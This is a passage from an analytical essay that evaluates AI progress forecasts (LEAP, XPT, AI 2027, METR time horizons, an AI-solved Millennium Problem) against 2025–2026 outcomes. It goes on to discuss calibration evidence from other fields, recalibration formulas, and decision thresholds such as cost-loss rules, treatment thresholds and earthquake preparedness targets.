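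As in the XPT, forecasters' accuracy was no guide to whose long-range view was right. People who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than people who expected it later, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

### LEAP's forecasts and the results of 2026

In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel a similar question about FrontierMath, whose problems usually take expert mathematicians hours or days. The best score in Epoch AI's own tests was then 19%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives the experts' median answers for three dates. Each expert stated a median and two quartiles, the values with a 25% and a 75% chance of being too high.

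| Date | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 23% | 31% | 41% |
| End of 2027 | 38% | 55% | 70% |
| End of 2030 | 52% | 75% | 93% |

The score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, just inside the upper quartile. AI Digest's respondents had come closer, forecasting 40%, although they answered about half a year earlier. But Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the score had reached 94% by September 2026. The experts had given only about a one-in-four chance of a score that high by the end of 2030.

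Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of the LEAP panel, scored his own forecasts. He lists his FrontierMath forecast as 32% for the end of 2026, but it was probably for the end of 2025, because LEAP asked about 1 January in 2026, 2028 and 2031. His forecast would then be about 9 points too low, rather than more than 60.

He gives two reasons why he underestimated AI progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. He had also treated benchmark scores as if they rose by a steady number of points. Low scores tend to multiply, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

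Another LEAP question used METR's time horizon measure. METR gives AI systems software tasks and compares the results with how long human experts need for the same tasks. A system with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert three hours, though the system may finish them much faster.

When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four fifths of the rise that the median expert had expected over eight months had come in less than three weeks. Todd had forecast 6 hours for the end of the year, and in October he considered that forecast on track.

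The experts' answers about time horizons also fit together poorly. The growth they forecast, from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months, implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would pass eight hours in autumn 2027, yet the median expert's 50% date for eight hours was 2030. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026 or they did not compare their two answers.

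Other LEAP forecasts were also too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that about three quarters of superforecasters expected AI to score below 60% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by 2030. Todd reports that AI scored 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

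Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. He estimates that what those leaders promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months. The ranking is informal, since the groups did not all answer the same questions.

### A scenario that was too fast

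The AI Futures Project erred in the other direction. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario for AI development from 2025 to 2027 that includes many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared these predictions with what happened and expressed each result as a pace. If the scenario allowed six months for a change that took eight, the pace was 75%.

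In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. The details varied widely:

- The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected rise.
- OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, but the scenario had companies worth that much in June.
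- The time horizon grew at 104% of the pace that the group's forecasting model implied, but at only 66% of the pace shown in the graph it had published, which contained an error.

The overall figure depends on how the graders combined the results. They first averaged within categories, such as revenue or computing power, because they considered this the better indicator. Averaging all the predictions directly would have given 75%, and taking the median 84%.

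By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. Real progress probably explains some of the increase, but Lifland and colleagues had also changed what they counted. They dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, where progress had been very slow. They kept their least accurate prediction, which was about public attention to AI, though such attention is weak evidence of how fast the technology is advancing. Some events in the scenario had not happened. In the scenario, China had consolidated its AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this.

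A pace of 65% means that developments took about 1.5 times as long as in the scenario, and 90% means about 1.1 times as long. LEAP's experts were much further off on FrontierMath. They expected a score of 75% after about five and a half years, and AI passed it within about 15 months. So the AI Futures Project was closer than the typical LEAP expert on the speed of progress up to 2026. However, this comparison sets one benchmark against a set of predictions that the AI Futures Project chose and graded itself. The scenario was also meant as the single most likely path, and Todd notes that it ran faster than the group's median forecasts.

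### A Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to another, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd says that AI seems to have solved the problem, but that formal validation could take several years.

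Very few forecasters expected this so soon. Todd reports that respondents to the December 2024 ESPAI survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem of this kind. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) shows a median of December 2035 from 17 forecasters, though it requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Problem. Their median estimates were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

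The LEAP figures are close to what the historical rate would suggest. Mathematicians had solved one problem in 25 years. If solutions kept arriving at that rate, the chance of at least one more within $t$ years would be

$$1-e^{-t/25}$$

| By the end of | Chance at the historical rate | LEAP experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9% | 10% |
| 2030 | 19% | 20% |
| 2040 | 46% | 60% |

Up to 2030, the median expert's forecasts were about what one would expect if AI contributed to every solution but solutions came no more often than before. The experts may not have reasoned this way. Those with low forecasts often mentioned the historical rate, while those with high forecasts mostly ignored it or thought AI would change it.

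The optimists often cited Google DeepMind's chief executive, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. One expert quoted the Clay Institute's president, who said that June that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of them. If OpenAI's solution holds up, the optimists were right about the problem and nearly right about the date, but the solution came from OpenAI rather than Google DeepMind. Todd had given only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas.

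Some of the low forecasts reflected the Clay Institute's procedure for awarding prizes. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and the only award so far took more than seven years. Several LEAP respondents therefore considered a success by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, however good AI became. They may have read LEAP's rules too strictly, because the rules require a credible report from the institute that AI found or helped find a solution but don't mention the award. Still, the official answers for 2027 and 2030 could come well after a solution is found.

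### What one solution can show about a 20% forecast

Assume that the institute confirms the solution before the end of 2030. Like any single outcome, that would not prove the experts' 20% wrong.

But it can change how much we trust the panel. Suppose a planner had two theories about LEAP's 20% forecasts and thought them equally likely. One is that the forecasts are calibrated, and 20% of the events will happen. The other is that the panel is much too cautious about AI, and 50% will. One event that happens multiplies the odds of the second theory by

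$$\frac{0.5}{0.2}=2.5$$

which raises its probability from 50% to 71%. If the event had not happened by the deadline, the probability would have fallen to 38%. The planner would need five such events in a row, with independent causes, to reach 99%.

The early date strengthens the case somewhat. The solution came about a year after the LEAP survey. If the chance was the same each month, a 10% chance by the end of 2027 implies only a 4% or 5% chance by September 2026. On the same assumption, ESPAI's median of 2054 also implies about 4% by that date. The two surveys therefore imply almost the same probability for what happened, even though their medians were well over a decade apart.

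The solution is more useful for comparing individual experts. A quarter of the LEAP panel had given at least a 50% chance of a solution by 2030, and another quarter had given 10% or less. The first group deserves more trust on similar questions because it gave the event at least five times the probability that the second did.

All of this assumes that the planner picked the question before knowing the answer. If a panel makes ten independent and perfectly calibrated 20% forecasts, the chance that at least one of the events happens is $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%, so someone who looks back for a surprise will usually find one. Picking the question in hindsight is a weak explanation for the surprise here, because by October 2026 AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics. But those successes probably came from the same improvement in AI, so they aren't hundreds of separate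 tests.

### Shared causes and chosen questions

The same problem affects the whole record. In the XPT, the superforecasters gave low probabilities to all four AI results. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been the product of those probabilities:

$$0.093\times0.072\times0.201\times0.023\approx0.00003$$

But similar AI models, improving for similar reasons, produced all four results. At the other extreme, progress fast enough for Olympiad gold might have guaranteed the other three. In that case, the superforecasters' forecasts imply a 2.3% chance of all four, the same as their forecast for the gold medal. The experts' forecasts imply 0.2% if the results were independent and 8.6% if gold guaranteed the rest. The superforecasters' figures look too low on either assumption, while the experts may have been unlucky.

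The later misses also share a cause. Anyone who expected the faster trend of 2024 to fade would have forecast too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons at once. Forecasters repeated this one mistake across many questions, and another year of data could make it look smaller or larger.

Grading forecasts before their deadlines also makes forecasters seem to underestimate progress. A forecast of $90 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 was already wrong in July, when revenue passed $100 billion, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. Todd acknowledges that his own forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high. The XPT and the AI Digest survey avoid this bias because their organisers set the questions in advance and the reviewers waited for the deadlines. Forecasters in both still underestimated AI on most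 benchmarks, although by much less in the AI Digest survey.

The choice of questions can even determine whether forecasters appear to have expected too much or too little of AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By 15 August 2026, five of its twelve predictions had been settled, and only one, that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, had come true. The other four all overestimated AI progress, including predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. A list of bold claims by famous people will contain many that are too early, just as a list of hard benchmarks may contain many on which AI beat expectations. The Ledger also counts a prediction that comes true late as a miss, whether it is late by months or decades.

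### Tests, revenue and jobs

Benchmarks measure what AI can do in a test, but transformative AI is defined by its effect on society. For example, Epoch AI points out that the research tasks in RE-Bench are much tidier than real AI research, so a high score doesn't mean that AI can take over that research.

Todd says that he and most others expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that none have appeared. These forecasts have been correct so far, but they were easy, because GDP and employment usually change slowly and a forecast of no change would have done as well. Harder forecasts cover later dates. For example, LEAP's median expert expected white-collar jobs in the US to grow by 2% between the start of 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued.

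Forecasters did, however, underestimate how quickly companies and workers would adopt AI. Revenue grew much faster than they expected in both 2025 and 2026. Most LEAP panellists expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. The economy as a whole changed about as little as forecasters expected.

Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI, published an analysis of an earlier set of AI forecasts on Metaculus. Users had also underestimated progress on benchmarks in these forecasts, but they had overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. The error on benchmarks has therefore been more consistent than the error on economic effects.

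The best-known failed AI predictions were mostly about machines doing human jobs. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The Ledger lists that prediction as a miss. People remember such predictions partly because they failed, so they are no more representative than the Ledger's sample, but they show that AI experts sometimes expect progress too early.

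Simon and Hinton were also predicting something harder than a test score. A radiologist does much more than read images, and the occupations in ESPAI also involve many tasks. Forecasters can predict too late a date for AI to pass a given test and still predict too early a date for it to replace the people who do the work, so applying a single correction to all AI forecasts could make one of the two errors worse.

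## What a record in one field can say about AI timelines

Calibration records from other fields are a good reason to suspect that an AI timeline is miscalibrated, but they are little help in working out the direction of the error. Researchers have found overconfidence among officials and underconfidence among analysts. A planner who adjusts an AI panel's 20% to correct for an error measured in one field assumes that AI forecasters err in the same direction and by the same amount.

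### When judgement becomes reliable

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors in expert judgement, while Gary Klein studied the successes of firefighters and nurses. The two psychologists expected to disagree about when to trust an expert, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* they jointly concluded that skill develops only where the available signs reliably indicate what will happen and people get long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses who look after newborns, for example, can learn to recognise a dangerous infection before a blood test confirms it.

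Kahneman and Klein consider long-term political forecasting close to impossible. They point out that the twentieth century would have gone very differently if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. They also think expertise is usually narrow. Weather forecasters predict rain and temperature better than hail, and an auditor good at checking unpaid bills may be poor at noticing fraud. Similarly, someone good at predicting next year's benchmark scores may have no skill at predicting when AI will transform society.

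Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, checked AI timelines against a longer list of such conditions, including whether experts repeat the task and whether they can break it into parts. Only one condition clearly favoured AI forecasters, which was that people expect some of the predictions to be wrong. The lack of feedback was a particular problem. (The paper also reported that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a misread spreadsheet column, and both men agreed.)

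Feedback has improved since 2012. LEAP's panellists can now find out within months how AI did on FrontierMath or METR's software tasks, but they still get no feedback on their predicted dates for AGI.

Whether AI progress is regular enough to forecast depends on what it still requires. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish steady work, which people predict fairly well, from new insights, which they don't. The number of transistors on a chip grew predictably for decades because thousands of engineers kept working on it. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem, because they know how hard insight is to predict. Trends are a reasonable guide to the date of transformative AI if it needs only more computing power and engineering, but not if it needs an unknown number of new ideas.

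Even a smooth trend can mislead. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people disagree about transformative AI mainly because they hold different views of history and technological change, not because they know different technical facts. One of their examples is a long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects technology as a whole to keep growing exponentially, and Theodore Modis, who expects growth to level off in an S-curve. The early data can't settle this. On a standard S-curve with ceiling $L$, a quantity $x$ grows at the rate

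$$r\left(1-\frac{x}{L}\right)$$

so at a tenth of the ceiling it still grows at 90% of the exponential rate $r$. Modis himself misjudged a ceiling. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to stabilise at around 72%, but in the US it is now about 92%.

Safety engineers face a similar problem when they estimate the chance of a major accident, because they have few past cases and rarely learn whether an estimate was right. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) reviews the evidence on such estimates and concludes that expert judgement plausibly deserves extra weight, but only about local causes that the experts understand well. A climate scientist can estimate how much a given rate of emissions will warm the planet but has no such advantage in predicting how governments will respond. Likewise, AI researchers may know how a larger training run will change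 a test score without knowing how soon companies will reorganise their work around the result.

Rae and Alexander also say that experts who lack relevant cases give narrower ranges than laypeople without being more accurate. The COVID-19 survey is a counterexample, since the experts' ranges contained the outcome several times as often as the laypeople's. So experts can be better calibrated than laypeople even about a new kind of event, though in that survey they were still overconfident.

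AI timelines therefore meet few of the conditions for skill. But these conditions mainly concern whether experts know anything useful, which affects their resolution but doesn't determine their calibration. Ana's constant rain forecast was perfectly calibrated, and the Good Judgment Project's volunteers were well calibrated from the start. Poor conditions are a reason to trust the panel's 20% less, but they don't show whether the right figure is higher or lower.

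### How many outcomes a test needs

Suppose that a panel has given a 10% chance to each of many events, and we suspect that 20% of such events really happen. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, explains how to calculate the number of outcomes we would need to find out. For a test in one direction, the formula is

$$N=\left(\frac{z_1\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+z_2\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

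Here $p_0$ is the stated 10% and $p_1$ is the suspected 20%. Setting $z_1$ to 1.645 gives us a 5% chance of rejecting the forecasts of a calibrated panel, and setting $z_2$ to 0.84 gives us an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 20%. Then

$$N=\left(\frac{1.645\times0.3+0.84\times0.4}{0.1}\right)^2\approx69$$

or about 70 outcomes. We would expect 7 of the 70 events to happen if the panel were right and 14 if the true rate were 20%. In practice, we would reject the 10% if 12 or more happened. A calibrated panel would fail this test 4% of the time, and a panel that should have said 20% would fail it 77% of the time, slightly short of the target because events come in whole numbers. The formula relies on an approximation, but 70 outcomes are enough for it, as NIST recommends at least 50 for a rate of 10%.

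Smaller errors are much harder to find. To tell a true rate of 25% from a stated 20%, we would need about 420 outcomes.

The calculation also assumes that the outcomes are independent. Suppose a panel gives each of 70 AI milestones a 10% chance of arriving next year, and all of them depend on a single breakthrough that has a 10% chance of happening. The panel is perfectly calibrated, but either all 70 milestones will arrive or none will, so we learn no more than we would from one question. If each later year's milestones depended on a new breakthrough in the same way, the test would take 70 years.

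Real AI questions are less closely connected than this. But under Calleo's model, even a correlation of 0.25 would make it impossible to get the equivalent of 70 independent outcomes, and the arrival of transformative AI will itself provide only one.

Some records from other fields are long enough to measure calibration well. Friedman's officials, for instance, made more than 60,000 assessments. But a larger sample would only tell us more precisely how those people did on those questions. To know whether an error carries over to a new field, we would need to know how much calibration varies between fields, and each field gives us roughly one data point. Only a handful of fields have records good enough to compare.

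### Forecasts over 25 years

Most of the forecasts in these records covered a year or less, while an AI timeline covers decades. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a small study by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, is a rare exception. In the study, 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts on a topic if it was central to their professional work. The table shows the results of the 25-year forecasts.

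| | Nuclear weapons: experts | Nuclear weapons: others | Borders: experts | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability for events that happened | 72% | 52% | 37% | 41% |
| Average probability for events that did not | 9% | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| Brier score | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Brier score from stating the base rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The experts on nuclear weapons had about half the error of someone who gave every country the base rate, even though nobody could have known that rate in advance. The experts on borders did no better than the other forecasters. With each extra year, errors also grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

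Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the steps to a nuclear bomb are well defined, while political scientists have nothing as reliable for predicting when a region will break away. An expert on nuclear weapons can ask whether a country has an active programme and whether its government feels seriously threatened. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away from a bomb, and it tested one in 2006.

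This evidence of long-range skill is encouraging but thin. Only three countries on the list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. The significance tests count the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts for the same country as separate cases. The forecasters had about a minute per country, and because the scale went up in steps of 10 points, 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters "a sporting chance".

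Forecasting AI timelines is partly like forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons and partly like forecasting changes to borders. AI companies need chips, electricity and data centres, which outsiders can partly track, much as they track a country's nuclear facilities. But by 1988 several countries had already built nuclear weapons, so forecasters knew what building one required. No one has yet built transformative AI, so a closer match might be a forecast made in 1935 of when someone would build the first bomb. The effect of AI on society also depends on political and commercial decisions, which are probably as hard to predict as changes to borders.

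Over 25 years, the forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by about 6 percentage points and underestimated border changes by about 3. These were largely the same people, since most of those who answered the nuclear questions also answered the border questions. But both errors depend on a few events. If Iran had tested a bomb by 2013, the overestimate would have shrunk to about 1 point.

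Another of their errors could affect AI timelines more directly. If the yearly risk stays the same, a 10% chance within five years implies

$$1-0.9^2=19\%$$

within ten years and $1-0.9^5$, or 41%, within 25. Most forecasters who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their later figures by less than this. AI forecasters who do the same will give probabilities that are too low for later dates compared with their own figures for earlier ones. The effect would be hard to identify, though, because few people think the yearly chance of transformative AI is constant.

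Even a good record may not help anyone choose between long-range forecasts. In 1997 the experts on nuclear weapons gave a 5% chance that someone would use one in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. But for the next hundred years the two groups gave 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had been more accurate would barely change a forecast for that period. The XPT likewise found no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views about long-range risks.

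### Which way to move a 20% forecast

Anyone who still wants to correct the panel's 20% needs a formula. A common one works with log odds, where $\text{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

$$\text{logit}(p')=a\cdot\text{logit}(p)+b$$

*BRcal* (2024), which describes a software package for recalibration, uses the same formula with different symbols. A value of $a$ below 1 corrects overconfidence by moving every forecast towards 50%, and a value above 1 corrects underconfidence. $b$ corrects directional bias by moving every forecast up or down. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) explains how to estimate both from a forecaster's record.

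The formula is easier to apply to odds, where it raises the stated odds to the power $a$ and multiplies the result by $e^b$. A 20% forecast has odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. With $a=0.5$ and $b=0$, the odds become $0.25^{0.5}=0.5$, a probability of 33%. With $a=2$ and $b=0$, they become $0.25^2=0.0625$, a probability of 6%. With $a=1$ and $b=1$, they become $0.25\times2.72=0.68$, a probability of about 40%.

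| Correction | 20% becomes | Records that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| $a=0.5$, $b=0$ | 33% | Overconfidence: Friedman's officials, COVID-19 experts |
| $a=2$, $b=0$ | 6% | Underconfidence: Canadian intelligence analysts |
| $a=1$, $b=1$ | 40% | Probabilities too low: AI test results in the XPT |
| $a=1$, $b=-1$ | 8% | Probabilities too high: doctors' diagnoses, American intelligence reports |
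| None | 20% | Good calibration: British doctors' survival forecasts |

These are round numbers, but $a=2$ exactly matches Mandel and Barnes's correction, which changes 25% to 10%. The correction for Friedman's officials would be stronger than the one in the table, raising 20% to about 36%. For the American intelligence reports, a $b$ of about −2 fits better than −1 and would lower 20% to 3%.

The XPT record supports a positive $b$ but doesn't determine its size. All four of the AI results happened, so a larger $b$ always makes the corrected forecasts fit better. With no limit on $b$, the formula would give every AI milestone a probability of 100%. The value $b=1$ is therefore only an illustration.

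The correction also depends on whether the forecast comes from one person or a group. Friedman's officials answered alone, but the panel's 20% is a summary of many people's answers. Rae and Alexander cite work by Baron and colleagues which found that moving pooled probabilities towards 0% or 100% makes them more accurate. One reason is that random errors can move a forecast near 0% or 100% further towards the middle than towards the end of the scale, and averaging doesn't remove this effect. If each panellist's forecast needed $a=0.5$ and the pooled forecast then needed $a=2$, the two corrections would cancel and the forecast would stay at 20%.

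Correcting for overconfidence doesn't always make AI arrive sooner. The next table applies three of the corrections to LEAP's approximate overall probabilities for AGI.

| Chance of AGI by | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Overconfidence corrected ($a=0.5$) | 33% | 45% | 55% | 67% |
| Underconfidence corrected ($a=2$) | 6% | 31% | 69% | 94% |
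| Probabilities raised ($b=1$) | 40% | 64% | 80% | 92% |

Setting $a=0.5$ widens the timeline. AGI becomes more likely by 2039 but less likely by 2100, and the 50% date stays in the late 2050s. With $b=1$, the 50% date moves to about 2043. A planner who knows only that "experts are overconfident" therefore has reason to prepare for both earlier and later arrival.

### Whether to use other fields' records at all

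The main argument against borrowing a correction from another field is that it can easily make a forecast worse. Rae and Alexander warn that trying to compensate for an assumed bias in a whole group of experts is "a recipe for dramatically increasing rather than decreasing error". If the true chance is 6% and a planner raises a forecast from 20% to 40%, the error grows from 14 percentage points to 34.

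Even for the same people, a record on one set of questions may not predict performance on another. Rae and Alexander describe a continuing dispute, some 25 years after Cooke's classical model first appeared, about whether experts' results on its test questions predict their results on the target questions. Bolger and Rowe argue that the test mainly rewards skill at expressing probabilities, so someone who knows little about the subject can outscore an expert. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward good calibration, and that there is no reason to think calibration doesn't carry over to the target questions. Anyone who uses intelligence analysts' records to correct AI researchers' forecasts has to assume far more than Cooke does.

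Rae and Alexander would rather experts describe a risk and explain the uncertainty than put a number on it. Such explanations would help a planner understand why experts disagree, but a planner deciding how much to spend by 2030 will still rely on some probability, even if nobody writes it down.

The best argument for using the records is that leaving the 20% unadjusted assumes that $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, and few of the groups that researchers have studied come close to both. Tetlock and colleagues describe a similar argument, that giving track records no weight implies certainty that we can learn nothing from the past. They also report the sceptics' worry that such research falsely reassures people that they can know the unknowable.

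Two findings carry over to AI timelines better than others: individual experts' ranges were too narrow in most of the studies that asked for ranges, and combining several people's forecasts usually helped. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, combining forecasts helped most at 25 years, the longest forecast period, where a simple average did slightly better than a more complicated method. These findings support pooling AI forecasts and doubting any individual's narrow range of dates, but they don't support raising or lowering the pooled 20%.

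A planner can still use the conflicting corrections by giving each a weight. If she thinks each of the five figures in the first table of corrections is equally likely to be the right one, her own probability should be their average, calculated here from less rounded figures:

$$\frac{33.3+5.9+40.5+8.4+20}{5}\approx22\%$$

This is almost where she started. If she gives half the weight to the 40%, because it is the only one based on AI forecasts, and divides the rest equally, she gets about 29%. The choice between 22% and 29% depends on how relevant she thinks four AI test results from the XPT are to the arrival of transformative AI. A longer record from medicine or intelligence analysis would not help her decide.

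## How other fields turn probabilities into preparedness targets

The difference between 22% and 29% matters only if it would change what a planner does. Doctors, engineers and governments regularly act on probabilities that nobody can fully check. They do this partly by asking whether a probability is above some threshold, which is often easier to judge than its exact value.

### The cost-loss rule

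The simplest threshold comes from weather forecasting. Suppose that protection against an event costs $C$, and that the event would cause a loss $L$ without it. Someone who acts pays $C$ whatever happens. Someone who doesn't act loses $L$ with probability $p$, or $pL$ on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average if

$$p>\frac{C}{L}$$

For example, a fruit grower can heat her orchard overnight for \$2,000, and a frost would otherwise destroy \$20,000 of fruit. Her threshold for heating is a 10% chance of frost, which is \$2,000 divided by \$20,000. If the chance is 5%, doing nothing loses her \$1,000 on average, which is less than the heating costs. If it is 20%, she loses \$4,000 on average, so she should heat the orchard, even though the heating will prove unnecessary on four such nights out of five.

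The rule lets her tolerate a lot of miscalibration. Whether frost follows 12% or 40% of her forecaster's 20% forecasts, she should still heat the orchard. An error costs her money only if the forecast and the actual frequency of frost are on opposite sides of 10%. A grower with a threshold of 18% would have much more reason to worry about calibration.

The example assumes that heating saves all the fruit. If it saves only half, she avoids a loss of \$10,000 and the threshold doubles to 20%. The example also assumes that she knows the loss and cares only about the average result. If one bad frost would bankrupt her, she should heat at a lower probability. Finally, she has only two options, but a government preparing for a disaster can usually choose how much to do, so each extra measure has its own threshold.

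### The treatment threshold

Pauker and Kassirer derived a similar rule for doctors in *Therapeutic Decision Making* (1975). Let $B$ be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and $H$ the net harm of treating one who doesn't. Treatment is better on average if $pB>(1-p)H$, which means

$$p>\frac{H}{B+H}$$

This is the cost-loss rule in different terms. A grower who heats is better off by $L-C$ if frost comes and worse off by $C$ if it doesn't. Substituting $L-C$ for $B$ and $C$ for $H$ gives $C/L$ again.

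If antibiotics do three times as much good to a patient with pneumonia as they do harm to a patient without it, the threshold is 25%. The two doctors in the earlier X-ray example ended up at 57% and 14%, so the first would prescribe antibiotics and the second wouldn't. If the benefit were nine times the harm, the threshold would be 10% and both would prescribe antibiotics, so the first doctor's overestimate would make no difference to this patient.

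In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the choice of whether to test. A test is useful only if its result could move the doctor across the treatment threshold. A threshold of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, or 0.33. A positive X-ray multiplies the odds by 2.57, so it can lift a patient over the threshold only if the odds start above

$$\frac{0.33}{2.57}=0.13$$

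which is a probability of about 11%. A clear X-ray multiplies the odds by 0.33, so it can bring a patient below the threshold only if the probability starts below about 50%. Outside the range from 11% to 50%, the doctor would make the same decision whatever the X-ray showed. (Any cost or risk of the test narrows the range further.) The typical practitioner in the American survey started at 80%, well above this range.

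Doctors can estimate the probability and describe the side effects, but judging how bad a side effect is compared with an untreated illness is partly up to the patient.

### Return periods in building codes

Building codes set a tolerated risk in advance, so that engineers don't have to choose one for every house. In many countries, engineers design ordinary buildings for a level of shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. They often express this as a return period, the average time between such events. If the events are independent and happen once every $T$ years on average, the chance of none in 50 years is $e^{-50/T}$. Setting this to 90% gives

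$$T=\frac{50}{-\ln 0.9}=\frac{50}{0.1054}\approx475\text{ years}$$

The same calculation for a 2% chance in 50 years gives a return period of about 2,475 years, which American codes have used for the most severe shaking they cover. A return period is an average interval, so shaking at the 475-year level could come next year, and there is a 37% chance that it won't come in the next 475 years.

Seismologists estimate the level of shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded at a given site in 50 years, known as the 475-year level. Whether that risk is acceptable is a choice about how much a society will pay for safer buildings. The European code recommends the 475-year level for ordinary buildings but lets each country choose a different one. Codes set a higher standard for hospitals than for nearby houses that face the same earthquakes, because a city needs its hospitals most after an earthquake.

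Decades of observation barely test such rates, so engineers also build in safety margins, which give some protection if the seismologists' estimate is wrong.

### The Nankai Trough: one target, two probabilities

Japan's government has set a preparedness target with a deadline for an earthquake whose probability its scientists officially estimate. The Nankai Trough, an undersea trench off the Pacific coast, has produced at least nine earthquakes of about magnitude 8 or 9 since the year 684, most recently in the 1940s. In 2013 the government's Earthquake Research Committee put the chance of another within 30 years at 60% to 70%. The figure rises each year that no such earthquake happens, and by January 2025 it was "about 80%".

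These figures rest on the assumption that the more the ground rises in one earthquake, the longer the wait until the next. The evidence came from one harbour, Murotsu, and three earthquakes. The committee's secretariat gives revised measurements in *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について* (2025). The ground there rose about 1.83 metres in 1707, and the next earthquake came 147 years later. It rose about 1.13 metres in 1854, and the next came after 91 years. Both waits were about 80 years per metre of rise. At that rate, the rise of 1.02 metres in 1946 would mean a wait of about 82 years, until 2028.

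But the first two measurements have standard deviations of about half a metre. If the ground rose 1.65 metres in 1854 instead of 1.13, the rate was 55 years per metre and the next earthquake was due in 2002. If it rose 0.61 metres, the next earthquake is due in 2098. These dates use only the 1854 earthquake, while the official calculation uses all the data. At Parkfield, a similar rule based on how far the fault had slipped gave a date that was much too early.

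On 26 September 2025 the committee replaced the 80% with two ranges. The first, "60–90% or more", still uses the harbour data but allows for errors in it. The second, "20–50%", uses only the dates of the six earthquakes since 1361, as the committee does for most other undersea earthquakes. Each is a 70% range, so even someone who trusts the model should not be surprised if the right figure lies outside it. The committee says it can't tell which model is better. Its chair, Naoshi Hirata, is quoted in Adnkronos' *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (2025) as saying, "It may be more than 30 years away but may come within a year."

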